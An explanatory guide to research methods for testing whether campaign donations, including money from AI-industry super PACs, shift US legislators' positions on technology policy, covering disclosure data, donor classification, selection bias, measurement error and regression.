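# How to Test Whether Donor Money Shifts Legislators' Positions on Technology

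## What it means for money to shift a position

Campaign finance is the raising and spending of money to win elections. In the United States, most of that money comes from private donors, including companies, trade associations and wealthy people whose businesses depend on the laws the winners will write. Donors often give to legislators who later vote the way the donors want, but it is surprisingly hard to determine whether the money influenced those votes.

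Most people think that donations influence legislators. Weschle (2023), in *Campaign Finance*, cites a 2015 New York Times poll in which 85 percent of respondents said that legislators sometimes or most of the time promote policies that directly help their donors. In a 2002 survey, only 13 percent of US state legislators said that contributions have no effect on the content or passage of bills. Political scientists have been much less sure, partly because most early studies of votes found weak effects or none.

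### How money reaches a campaign

The simplest way to support a candidate is to give money directly to the campaign. According to *Contribution limits* for 2025–2026 from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the federal rules, one person may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. A primary and a general election count separately, so a candidate who runs in both can take $7,000 from the same donor.

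Companies may not give their own funds to federal candidates, but they can sponsor a political action committee (PAC). The PAC is a registered body that collects voluntary donations, mainly from the company's employees and shareholders, and gives limited sums directly to candidates. Unions and trade associations have PACs too. A PAC that qualifies as "multicandidate" may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

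A super PAC may raise and spend without limit, and may take money from companies and unions, but the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* bars it from giving to candidates. Instead, it pays for independent expenditures, which support or oppose a candidate without being coordinated with any campaign.

Donors can also give to political parties. Federal law used to cap what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. The Supreme Court struck down that cap on June 30, 2026, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports, while the limits on gifts to candidates stayed in place. A party can now spend any amount on a race in coordination with its candidate. The filings name the party's donors, but they don't link a donor to a particular race unless the donor earmarked the gift for one candidate.

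Some nonprofits don't have to name their donors at all. As USAFacts' *Dark money definition* explains, a donor can give to a social welfare group or a trade association, which then buys political advertising or gives the money to a super PAC. The super PAC's report lists the group but not the group's donors. Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, counted at least $1.9 billion from undisclosed sources in the 2024 election cycle. Of that, $1.3 billion went to super PACs, and only about $43 million was spending that the nonprofits reported to the FEC themselves. Petry (2026), in *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden*, adds that some groups time their activity so that even traceable money stays hidden until after Election Day.

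Campaign money is also only one of the ways a company can influence a legislator. In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) estimate that PAC gifts, lobbying, politically motivated charity, employees' votes and the value of political connections together averaged about $7 million per S&P 500 company in 2015–2016. A firm that donates to a legislator may be lobbying the same legislator that month, so a test of donations has to consider that the lobbying may be what shifted the legislator's position.

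### What counts as a position

A position is easiest to see in a roll-call vote, which records each legislator's choice by name. Legislators also take positions when they sponsor or cosponsor bills, offer amendments, question witnesses and make speeches. Silence can be a position too, and it can be very valuable to a donor. For example, a committee chair who never schedules a hearing on a bill has taken a position on it without casting a vote.

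Weschle's review gives good reasons to look beyond the final vote. Donors and legislators both have an incentive to hide a favor, and a roll call is about the most public act in a legislature. Changing a sentence or two while a bill is still in committee can be worth a fortune to one company without anyone else noticing. In *Buying Time*, Hall and Wayman (1990) argued that the effects of money are more likely to appear in committee, where a small group of members works out the text, than on the floor, where the whole chamber votes.

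All of these are actions, and legislators can change how they act without changing their minds. A legislator who privately dislikes a bill may still vote for it or quietly stop fighting it. None of the methods in use can measure what legislators sincerely believe, but there are often written records of what they do and when they start or stop doing it.

### The causal question

To say that money shifted a legislator's position is to claim that the legislator would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, which researchers call a counterfactual. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman trace the common weakness of earlier studies to this problem. Because donors choose strategically whom to fund and legislators respond strategically, the legislators who received nothing are a poor guide to how the recipients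 would have behaved without the money.

A testable claim needs more detail than political argument usually supplies. "Had the industry's PAC not given the senator $10,000 before March, the senator would have voted against the amendment in June" is better than "The industry bought that senator" because it names the donor, the sum, the date and the act. Even then, "without the money" can mean removing one check and leaving everything else the same, or taking the donor out of politics altogether. These can have different answers, because a legislator who loses one check may carry on exactly as before in the hope of getting the next.

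Researchers can almost never tell whether money changed a particular legislator's vote, because they can't observe how that legislator would have voted without it. They can estimate an average effect across many legislators, using a comparison group to approximate how those legislators would have voted without the money. The quality of a study depends mostly on how good that approximation is.

The causal question is also different from the legal one. According to the FEC's summary of the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, the only corruption Congress may target with campaign finance limits is the exchange of a contribution for an official act. A donor and a legislator might make that exchange over a vote the legislator was going to cast anyway, which would be a crime even though the money didn't change the legislator's position. Donations might also shift a legislator's position without any such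 bargain.

### Six routes between money and a position

Six processes can put a donor's money and a legislator's position side by side, and the money does not always affect the position.

**Selection** means that donors give to legislators because those legislators already agree with them. It is very common. In a survey of individual donors that Weschle describes, 98 percent called ideological agreement with the candidate an extremely or somewhat important reason for giving.

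**Persuasion** means that money, or the hope or fear of it, changes what a given legislator does. This is what most people have in mind when they complain about donors. Some donors certainly behave as if they expect a return. Weschle reports that legislators who join an important committee start to receive more money from the industries it oversees, and that the money falls away when they leave. Agreement alone would not produce that pattern, since the legislators' opinions presumably did not change with the committee assignment. But the pattern is evidence about what donors hope to get, and they may be mistaken.

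With **replacement**, money changes who holds the seat, and the new holder acts differently. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, make the same distinction for voters, who may push politicians to change their policies or may simply choose between politicians whose policies are fixed. A researcher who finds that donors only select like-minded candidates therefore can't conclude that money has no effect. A donor who backs a like-minded challenger has persuaded nobody, but if the money wins the race, the seat's vote still changes.

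**Access** means that a donor gets a meeting or a hearing that a non-donor would not get. Kalla and Broockman tested this with real meeting requests to 191 congressional offices. When the request described the visitors as donors, 12.5 percent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent when it described them as constituents. Access may or may not lead to persuasion. Hall and Deardorff think of lobbying as a subsidy, in which the lobbyist supplies research, drafting and labor to legislators who already agree, so that they do more for the shared cause without changing their votes.

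**Reward** is money that a donor gives after a vote because of how the legislator voted. If you ignore the dates, it looks the same as persuasion. A reward that the legislator did not expect cannot have affected the vote, but if the legislator expected the reward and voted with it in mind, it counts as persuasion.

The last of these is **threat**, where a legislator gives way so that the donor's money does not go to an opponent. Strictly, this is persuasion by fear, but it needs separate treatment because the donor may never have to pay. In an example from Chamon and Kaplan's *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), an interest group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates in return for support and makes clear that it will give $10,000 to the opponent otherwise. In their model, the candidate responds as she would to a plain gift of $12,000, but the filings contain only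 the $2,000. Bombardini and Trebbi concede that their own totals have the same gap, because a company that credibly threatens to fund a primary challenger and gets its way has no expenditure to report.

| Route | What a researcher should find if it is at work |
|---|---|
| Selection | Recipients held the position before the first gift, and keep it if the donor stops giving |
| Persuasion | The same legislator moves toward the donor once money arrives or comes into prospect; similar legislators without that prospect do not move |
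| Replacement | The seat's position changes when its holder changes, and sitting legislators stay put |
| Access | Donors get more meetings and attention; effort on their issue may rise while votes stay the same |
| Reward | Giving rises after the vote, and goes to those who voted the donor's way |
| Threat | Legislators who received little or nothing move, above all where the donor could plausibly fund a rival |

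Donations and legislators' positions are usually linked in several ways at once. A PAC may give to a legislator who is already friendly, gain a meeting, and send another check after the vote as thanks.

### An example with 200 legislators

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose a donor gives money to 100 of a chamber's 200 legislators. Without the money, 70 of the recipients and 40 of the other legislators would have voted the donor's way. The money moves 5 recipients who would otherwise have voted against the donor.

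On the day, then, 75 of the recipients vote with the donor and 40 of the others do. A journalist who compares the two groups finds a gap of 35 percentage points, which makes a striking headline. The gap has two parts:

observed gap = (75 − 70) + (70 − 40) = 5 + 30 = 35

The 5 is persuasion. The 30 is selection, a difference that was there before the donor wrote a check. The whole problem lies in the number 70, which appears on no public record, because those 100 legislators did in fact receive money. The journalist knows 75 and 40. Those two totals fit any of the following worlds equally well:

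| Recipients who would have voted the donor's way without money | Selection | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 35 |
| 55 | 15 | 20 |
| 70 | 30 | 5 |
| 75 | 35 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | −5 |

In the last row the money backfires, perhaps because some recipients wanted to prove their independence. The possible range is wider still, because the missing number could be anything from 0 to 100, which puts the effect of the money anywhere from plus 75 to minus 25. With 2,000 legislators and the same percentages, the journalist would be more confident of the 35 but would know no more about how it splits. Learning the split requires information from outside the totals, such as earlier votes by the same people, the dates of the gifts, or a chance event that decided who got money.

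Selection can also hide an effect. Suppose the donor gives to 100 doubtful legislators instead of reliable supporters. Only 30 of them would have voted yes without the money, but 40 do with it. If 40 of the 100 legislators who received nothing also vote yes, there is no gap between the groups, even though the money changed ten votes. Kalla and Broockman describe this possibility, which is a good reason not to conclude from equal voting rates that money had no effect.

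A donor can also change votes through threats, without giving the legislator any money. If, in the first version, 6 of the 40 supporters who received nothing voted yes only because they feared the donor would fund an opponent, then the donor's money, spent and unspent, changed 11 votes. The observed gap is still 35, and even a researcher who somehow learned the missing 70 would report an effect of 5. Kalla and Broockman compare this mistake to judging the role of guns in robberies by counting only the robberies in which somebody fires.

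Money can change legislators' votes without changing the law. In the first version, the bill gets 115 of 200 votes and would have had 110 without the money. The money shifted five votes, but the bill would have passed that day either way.

### The statistical vocabulary

A **confounder** is something that affects both the money and the vote and so produces a misleading link between them. If legislators from districts full of technology workers both attract technology donors and favor technology companies, the district is a confounder. Researchers try to remove its influence by comparing recipients and non-recipients from similar districts, but this works only for confounders they have thought of and can measure. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) explains that the problem is especially bad for donations because groups give to legislators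 who are friendly or whose votes could decide the matter. Almost any predictor of a vote that the researcher leaves out will therefore also predict the money.

**Reverse causation** means that the supposed effect is really the cause. Here the vote brings in the money, as in the reward route. Ansolabehere and colleagues note that some contributions come before a vote and others come afterwards as payment, so a study that adds up a legislator's receipts for a whole two-year cycle can easily mistake one for the other.

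**Fixed effects** are a statistical adjustment that compares each legislator or district only with itself over time. A member who voted with the sugar industry both with and without its money counts as unchanged, however friendly she is to the industry. *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*, by Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, uses a pair of votes on sugar subsidies in this way. The adjustment removes the effect of any confounder that stays constant, such as a lifelong belief in farm support, but not of one that changes over time. If a member changes her mind for her own reasons and the industry funds her as a result, the adjustment cannot distinguish her from a member whom the industry persuaded.

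A result has **statistical significance**, by the usual convention, if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. The term often misleads people because significance is evidence against chance, while the main concern here is selection. In the 200-legislator example, chance would typically move the gap between the groups by about 6.5 points. A gap of 35 points is more than five times that, so it is clearly significant, but selection still accounts for six-sevenths of it. Significance also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Ansolabehere and colleagues complain that few of the studies they surveyed gave enough information for a reader to work out how large the effects were.

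A study can also have the opposite problem and be too small to detect a real effect. The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually detect, conventionally four times out of five. If a lottery instead of the donor had picked which 100 of the 200 legislators got money, there would be no selection, and each half would start with about 55 supporters. If the money again added 5 supporters, the true comparison would be 60 against 55. But chance typically moves such a gap by about 7 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times that, or roughly 20 points. Even this experiment would detect the real effect of 5 points only about one time in nine. Detecting it reliably would take some 1,500 legislators in each group, but Congress has only 535 voting members.

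A finding of "no significant effect" can mean that the money had no effect or that the study could not have detected one. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, only 9 legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at equal rates in offices that were told about donors and offices that were not. Kalla and Broockman rightly conclude that this result provides little evidence about whether access wins support for a bill.

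### Why technology is a hard case

Congress votes on sugar subsidies repeatedly, and members have had years to settle their views on them. Votes on technology policy are much rarer. A bill on artificial intelligence may reach the floor once or not at all, which leaves a fixed-effects study with no repeated votes by the same member to compare. A nearly unanimous vote is almost useless for measuring the effect of donations, because recipients and non-recipients voted alike.

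On a new issue, legislators also have no earlier position to compare with their current one. Suppose a representative who has never mentioned preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws, takes a donation in the spring and supports preemption in the summer. The donor may have persuaded the representative, but could equally have predicted the representative's first opinion from a private conversation or a general dislike of regulation. A researcher who has only the public record cannot see what information the donor had.

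In long-running disputes, party predicts most votes before donations are considered, so accounting for party does much to separate selection from persuasion. It helps less when an issue divides each party internally. On preemption, a conservative who wants light regulation can disagree with one who wants Washington to leave the states alone, and a Democrat who worries about consumers can disagree with one whose district depends on technology jobs. A standard liberal-conservative score, built from votes on taxes and health care, may be of very little use in predicting either split, and researchers can mistake the differences it misses for the effect of money.

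Money may have more influence here, for the same reasons. Chamon and Kaplan's model assumes that candidates have fixed views on major ideological questions and will bargain only over "pliable" ones. An unfamiliar technical rule that few voters follow fits that description rather well, but it may not for long. PACs in more politicized industries give less strategically and more by ideology, according to research that Weschle cites, so the reasons for giving may change just as the votes begin to accumulate. And once donors line up on both sides of an issue, as they have on AI, the effects of their money can cancel out, leaving an estimate near zero even though both sides had an effect.

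## Measuring the money and the positions

To test whether money shifted positions, a researcher needs to know how much each legislator received from the donors being studied, when the money arrived, and what position the legislator took before and after. Most of this data is public. But nobody designed the filings for this purpose, and turning them into one number per legislator takes many small decisions, some of which can change the result.

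### What the Federal Election Commission collects

Once an individual's gifts to a House or Senate campaign exceed $200 in an election cycle, the campaign must list the donor's name, address, employer and occupation, with the date and amount of each gift, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions*. Smaller donors can stay anonymous, but this hardly matters here because technology executives tend to give thousands of dollars.

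Campaigns normally file every quarter, so a gift from early January may not become public until mid-April. Between 20 days and 48 hours before an election, however, a campaign must report any gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours (FEC, *48-Hour Notices*). PACs and parties don't have to do this for the money they receive (FEC, *Only candidates file 48-hour notices for $1,000+ contributions*, 2018), so a super PAC can take $5 million two weeks before a general election and not name the donor until after election day.

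Spending on the ads becomes visible much sooner. Under the rules in the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a PAC must report within 48 hours when its spending on a race reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours when it reaches $1,000 in the last 20 days before the election. The deadline is counted from when the ad reaches the public, not from when the group pays for it. Both the date of each gift and the date of the filing that disclosed it are worth recording, because a legislator can know about a check to her own campaign the day it arrives but may learn about a check to a hostile super PAC only from the filing.

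The FEC needs at least four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and it lost that quorum in spring 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on December 7 that the FEC had only two commissioners and that the Senate looked likely to confirm two more that evening. By then, more than 300 enforcement cases had piled up. The FEC kept publishing reports and flagging missing data throughout, so its records cover those 19 months. But a committee that left out an employer or filed late in that period had little reason to fear a quick penalty, so a researcher should check whether errors become more common after April 2025.

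### Lobbying reports, tax filings and hidden donors

Companies disclose lobbying separately, under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A lobbying firm must register once it expects more than $3,500 from a client in a quarter, and an organization with its own lobbyists once it expects to spend more than $16,000, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*. The organization must also have at least one employee who makes two or more lobbying contacts and spends 20 percent of their time on lobbying, according to Gross (2026) in *Compliance Webinar*. A chief executive who phones a senator once a month can easily fall below the 20 percent threshold.

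Registered lobbyists file quarterly reports that name the client, the issues, and the chamber or agency they contacted. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.02 million. The quarterly reports don't name the individual legislators contacted, so it is hard to rule out lobbying, rather than donations, as the cause of a shift in position.

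Records are better for lobbyists who bundle, meaning they collect other people's checks for a campaign. In 2026, a campaign must name any lobbyist whose bundled contributions exceed $24,000 in a reporting period, according to the FEC. The rule doesn't cover executives who bundle but aren't lobbyists.

Some political groups, known as 527 groups after the section of the tax code that covers them, report to the Internal Revenue Service instead of the FEC. In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, a study of cryptocurrency money and House Democrats, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that these filings show abundant crypto money going to state Democratic party organizations. FEC totals omit this money, and the two agencies' records are hard to combine because their formats are so different.

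Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, must name its donors, but its main opponent, Public First, works partly through a nonprofit, which can legally keep its donors secret. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First is public because Anthropic announced it, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Researchers can add announced gifts by hand, but they can't know how much money on either side remains unannounced.

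### Which databases still work

The FEC offers its records as bulk files and through an API, which lets computer programs request them. According to eventures' *FEC Services for Financial Campaign Data Disclosure*, the API normally allows 1,000 requests an hour, each returning 100 contributions. Ferguson and colleagues report about 75 million transactions in a recent election cycle. Downloading that many through the API would take 750 hours, or about a month, so the bulk files are the only practical choice for large datasets.

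OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that cleans the filings and labels donors by industry, is still active. Its *2025 Annual Report* counts 525 million records and describes a new platform, due in 2026, that combines federal and state data. But free access has narrowed. OpenSecrets stopped registering new API users in April 2025 and charges for custom datasets, according to Bellingcat. FollowTheMoney, a database that merged into OpenSecrets, no longer updates its federal data. In the Google Groups forum *opensecrets open data*, someone advised a user looking for 2024 contributions to try DIME, a Stanford University database.

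These services are good for a first look, but Ferguson and colleagues consider all published totals, including some reused in well-known academic studies, too unreliable for rigorous work. They also warn that transaction identification numbers in the FEC's own records occasionally disappear and come back as the FEC updates its files. Anyone who builds a dataset should therefore save a copy of the raw download and report its date, as they did with their download from August 19, 2025.

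### Deciding who is an AI donor

FEC forms have no field for a donor's industry, so the researcher has to assign one. The data appendix to *Move Fast and Break Everything* describes a method that should carry over well from crypto to AI.

Ferguson and colleagues began with a list of just under 40 committees with clear crypto ties. Some were obvious from their names, such as the Coinbase Innovation PAC. Less obvious ones included the Commonwealth Unity Fund, which spent $2.1 million against Senator Elizabeth Warren in 2024 and made the list because all of its donors were large crypto investors.

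They then traced what the donors to these committees had given elsewhere and found another $209 million. Next they searched the filings for crypto companies, industry words such as "blockchain", and people on Forbes lists of crypto billionaires, and checked the matches by hand.

They found about $765 million in crypto money from 2021 to 2025. The 316 donors to the core committees, together with their super PACs, accounted for about 89 percent of it. The name searches added 988 more donors but only $78 million. The average was more than $2 million per donor in the first group and about $79,000 in the second, so a researcher with limited time should get the biggest donors right first.

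The searches miss donors who don't name their company. Many large donors give their occupation as "retired" or "not employed" even though they sit on boards or run investment funds. In the 2024–25 records, Ferguson and colleagues found about 1,200 contributions from people with verifiable crypto ties who reported no useful employer. These made up 7 percent of the transactions and came to $1.5 million, including $846,000 to candidates. That is small next to $765 million, but more than half of the House Democrats in the study received less than $10,000 each, so one missed gift can greatly change a legislator's total.

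The remedy is to merge all the records that belong to one person. If "William Smith, retired" and "Bill Smith, Coinbase" are the same man, a single record with the company's name is enough to label all his gifts. But about 8 million distinct donor entries produce tens of trillions of possible pairs, so the program that Ferguson and colleagues used first sorts the records into small groups of plausible matches. Within each group, it estimates how likely each pair is to be the same donor, using a model trained on more than 30,000 pairs that people had labeled. The estimate takes into account nicknames, the distance between addresses and how common a name is, so matching two records for Mike Johnson requires stronger evidence than matching two for Haim Saban. Finally, the program merges the likely matches into one donor.

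They tested the program on crypto donors they had verified by hand. Of the records it assigned to a donor, 98.9 percent belonged to that donor, and it found 99.9 percent of each donor's records. For a version that compared only the spelling of the basic fields, those figures were 90.8 and 97.5 percent, respectively. Even with the better version, they advise checking the records again before discussing any individual politician.

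### Broad and narrow definitions

Ferguson and colleagues counted only firms and investors with clear ties to crypto. They left out most venture capitalists, although many of them probably support the industry. Deciding which donors to count is much harder for AI. A chipmaker or a cloud company has a large stake in AI policy, but it also cares about taxes, trade and antitrust law, and its PAC may be giving for any of those reasons.

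Suppose two representatives have the following invented receipts:

| What counts as AI money | Representative A | Representative B |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from AI developers' PACs and staff | $20,500 | $5,000 |
| The same, plus investors who mainly back AI | $27,500 | $5,000 |
| The same, plus the PACs of large technology companies | $47,500 | $65,000 |
| The same, plus ads by AI super PACs | $447,500 | $65,000 |

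A has received four times as much as B by the narrowest definition, less than B when the large companies are included, and almost seven times as much with the ads. None of these totals is wrong, but a researcher who sees the votes before picking a definition can probably find one that supports almost any conclusion. It is best to choose the definition in advance and also report the results under the others. The last row usually matters most. In the crypto dataset, two-thirds of the money was super PAC advertising.

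The dataset also needs separate columns for AI money that favors lighter regulation and AI money that favors stricter rules. The crypto industry mostly wanted the same thing from Congress, but AI donors are working against each other, so adding Leading the Future's spending to Public First's would produce a total with no clear meaning. A donor's industry doesn't reliably indicate which column to use. According to WYSU, the crypto investor Chris Larsen started a super PAC that spent $3.3 million to support Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wants stricter AI regulation.

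### Counting each dollar once

The same dollar often appears in the filings more than once. When one committee gives to another, both may report the gift. A donation made through ActBlue or WinRed, the services that process online gifts for Democrats and Republicans, can appear in both the service's report and the campaign's. Committees also file amended reports that repeat earlier entries.

AI groups move money in the same way. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent $10 million to each of two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, in the second quarter of 2026. Adding up the receipts of all three would count that $20 million twice. Published fundraising figures for Leading the Future already disagree. WYSU reports that it raised more than $75 million by July, while Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*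 (2026) reports more than $100 million in June. The gap could come from pledges, affiliates or transfers, and a researcher who copies one figure will not know which.

Joint fundraising committees let a donor write one large check, which the committee divides among several candidates and party bodies. If a donor gives $100,000 and $7,000 of it reaches a senator's campaign, the senator's total should rise by $7,000. The formulas for dividing the money are generally not public, and Ferguson and colleagues could not always trace it because someone in the chain sometimes failed to report. They counted only the money that reached committees the candidate controlled.

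They also subtracted spending against a candidate from that candidate's total. This is reasonable for measuring how much the industry likes a candidate, but not for measuring the effect of threats. An attack ad may push a legislator toward the donor, but subtracting the spending treats it as pushing the legislator away. Recording spending on attacks in a separate column avoids this problem.

### Recording positions

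A single roll-call vote is the most precise measure of a position because it has a date, concerns a specific text, and requires every member present to choose. But a yes or no doesn't show how strongly a member feels, and when an AI clause is part of a large spending bill, the vote may have little to do with AI.

Interest groups combine several votes into a score. ACLU of New Jersey describes a typical score, in which the American Civil Liberties Union used 12 House bills and 7 Senate bills in 2025 and gave each member the percentage of votes that matched its position. With only seven Senate votes, changing one moves a senator's score by about 14 points. Heritage Action (2026), a conservative group, used 12 votes and 8 cosponsorships. Both scores cover many subjects, so a member's position on AI has little or no effect on them. Groups also often choose votes that separate friends from opponents,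 which can make members look more extreme than they are.

Cosponsorship is available much earlier than a vote, since members can sign a bill that never reaches the floor. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists active AI bills that a researcher could use. But few members sign any given bill. The AIP's *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026* (2026) page shows four cosponsors, and there is no reason to think the rest of the House opposes it. Signatures also don't all mean the same thing. Bores and Micah Lasher both cosponsored New York's AI safety law, but WYSU reports that Lasher did not face the same industry attacks. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher version, and then supported the weaker version that became law.

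Speeches, press releases and interviews are more frequent and can show a change of position within weeks. But someone has to interpret them, and legislators can be vague. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman who ran for governor of Florida, had $5 million in backing from Leading the Future, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran ads for him and cited his apparent opposition to preemption. If groups with millions of dollars at stake can both see him as an ally, a research assistant may also struggle to classify his position. The usual safeguard is to write down the coding rules, have two people apply them separately without knowing who received money, and report how often they agree.

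Questionnaires avoid much of this vagueness by asking everyone the same thing, including challengers who have never cast a vote. Axios reports that Public First Action sent candidates one covering transparency, child protection, whistleblowers, and the balance between federal and state rules. But the groups behind it also spend money on elections, and candidates know it. Candidates may give the answers that attract support, and those who expect to disappoint may not reply. The answers are still a useful record of what candidates will commit to in public, but a poor baseline for what they thought before there was a prospect of money.

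### Why a general ideology score is not enough

Researchers often summarize a legislator's whole voting record in one or two numbers. The best-known method, NOMINATE, treats each legislator as a point on a map and each roll call as a choice between a "yes" point and a "no" point. It assumes that legislators usually vote for the nearer point. A program searches for the arrangement of points that makes the actual votes most probable. Two legislators who nearly always vote together end up close to each other, whatever the votes were about.

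A score based on a member's whole voting record is a poor substitute for good votes on AI, because it doesn't isolate her position on AI. Suppose a member casts 500 votes in a Congress and two of them concern AI. If a donor persuades her to switch both, 0.4 percent of her record changes and her score barely moves. A study that used the score as its outcome would find no effect of the money, even though the donor changed both of her AI votes.

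The map's main dimension also runs from left to right, which is not how the AI debate divides. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a draft AI bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Leading the Future and Public First each support candidates from both parties.

The scores are more useful as a control for general ideology, and Ferguson and colleagues use them that way, with some caution. A score from before the donations began is safer, because one from the same Congress may include the vote under study, and adjusting for it can then remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

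### How random errors hide an effect

Even a careful dataset will contain mistakes. Random errors in the money variable push the estimated effect toward zero. They do not cancel out, even though some legislators' totals are too high and others too low.

In an example with four invented legislators, each additional $1,000 raises support for the donor's position by exactly one point, but each recorded sum is $10,000 too high or too low.

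| Legislator | True money | Recorded money | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50 |
| B | $20,000 | $30,000 | 50 |
| C | $40,000 | $30,000 | 70 |
| D | $40,000 | $50,000 | 70 |

With the true sums, $20,000 more money goes with 20 more points of support. The errors stretch the range of the money from $20,000 to $40,000, while the support scores stay where they were. The best-fitting line through the recorded data rises by only half a point per $1,000, so the study finds half the real effect. In general:

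estimated effect = true effect × variance of true money ÷ (variance of true money + variance of the errors)

Variance measures how spread out the numbers are. With money measured in thousands of dollars, the true sums and the errors each have a variance of 100, which gives 1 × 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.5.

Fixed effects, which compare each legislator only with herself over time, deal better with selection but can make this problem worse. Suppose her true receipts change little from one cycle to the next, with a variance of 25, while the errors are new each cycle and still have a variance of 100. The estimate would then be only a fifth of the real effect.

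Mistakes in recording positions can also shrink the measured gap between recipients and non-recipients. If coders record 10 percent of supporters as opponents and 10 percent of opponents as supporters, a true gap of 20 percentage points will be measured as 16.

This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true sums and to legislators' positions, but many are related. If donors use nonprofits mainly to help wavering legislators, whose votes they most want to change, the money missing from the data could distort the estimate in either direction. A good way to find out which kind of error a dataset has is to check a random sample of legislators by hand and compare the errors for supporters and opponents.

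## Comparing donations and votes on a single bill

Researchers most commonly test for the influence of money by checking whether legislators who received more from interested donors were more likely to vote the way those donors wanted on one roll-call vote, after adjusting for other things that predict the vote. This design needs only public records and a single vote, so researchers often try it first on a new technology bill.

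### The equation

The tool is regression, a statistical method that finds the equation that best predicts an outcome from several factors at once. The simplest version is:

vote = a + b × money + c × party + d × ideology + e × district traits + error

The vote is coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the error term covers everything else that affected it. The important number is b, the coefficient on money. If money is measured in thousands of dollars and b is 0.01, then among legislators with the same party, ideology score and district traits, an extra $1,000 is associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a yes vote.

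The earlier example with 200 legislators, in which recipients and non-recipients differed by 35 points, shows what the adjustment does. Now suppose the legislators belong to two parties:

| | Received money | Received nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 72 of 80 voted yes (90%) | 34 of 40 voted yes (85%) |
| Party B | 3 of 20 voted yes (15%) | 6 of 60 voted yes (10%) |

Within each party, the gap is only 5 points. The regression gives the same answer:

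vote = 0.10 + 0.05 × money + 0.75 × party

Here the variable "money" is 1 for recipients, and "party" is 1 for members of Party A. Most of the 35-point gap exists because the donor gave mainly to Party A, which favored the bill anyway.

The remaining 5 points are the effect of the money only if, without it, recipients would have voted like non-recipients in the same party. More generally, b is causal only if nothing in the error term is related to the money. The money also has to come before the vote, and the controls can't be things the money changed. The table doesn't show whether these conditions hold. If the donor picked the friendliest members of each party, all 75 recipients might have voted yes without the money, and the regression estimate would still be 5 points.

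### What surveys of these studies found

Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, money had no statistically significant effect or more money went with less support for the donors' position. They concluded that legislators' votes depend almost entirely on their own beliefs, their voters and their party.

This figure depends heavily on how you count. The table gives complete counts for 34 of the 36 studies, which total 124 significant results in 472 tests, or 26 percent. But four large studies account for more than half of the tests, and only 13 percent of theirs were significant, compared with 41 percent in the other 30 studies. If every study gets equal weight, the average share of significant results is 51 percent.

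The 51 percent figure may be too high. Every test was significant in ten of the studies, but none of those ten had more than six tests, and researchers who report only one or two tests may have left out the ones that failed. Still, "one in four" describes tests, not studies. Ansolabehere and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their working paper, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, that only one in four studies supports the idea that contributions buy votes. In their published table, 30 of the 34 studies had at least one significant result in the expected direction.

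Two reviews from 2005 came to different conclusions. Stratmann's meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many studies, found a significant effect of money on votes. *The Influence of Campaign Contributions on the Content and Passage of Bills* (Powell 2006) reports that Stratmann used the same 36 studies as Ansolabehere and colleagues.

Roscoe and Jenkins (2005), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting*, pooled more than 350 tests from more than 30 studies and concluded that money influenced one-third of the votes. Jenkins (2011), in *The Influence of Interest Groups on State Legislative Behavior*, gives a range of about 25 to 35 percent. This is very close to the 2003 survey's figure of one in four, so the disagreement is mostly about whether that share is large. Researchers also tend to study bills on which they already suspect that money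 mattered, so the estimate doesn't apply to all votes in Congress.

Roscoe and Jenkins also found that researchers were less likely to report a significant effect when they controlled for legislators' ideology or included more than one kind of contribution, such as business and labor money. This is what you would expect if some of the apparent effect in simpler models was due to selection.

### Why counting significant results says little about size

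If the money really did change five votes in the two-party example, the result would be significant only about one time in six, because with only 200 legislators the chance error is about as large as the effect. If 36 researchers each ran this study in a different chamber, only about six would get a significant result. Counting their results would make it look as if money usually does nothing, even though it changed five votes in every chamber.

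Averaging the 36 estimates would reduce the chance error to less than 1 point and make the 5-point effect obvious. A meta-analysis can therefore detect an effect that most of the individual studies missed. But averaging doesn't remove selection bias. If the donors in all 36 chambers favored members who already agreed with them, the average would be very precise but still too high.

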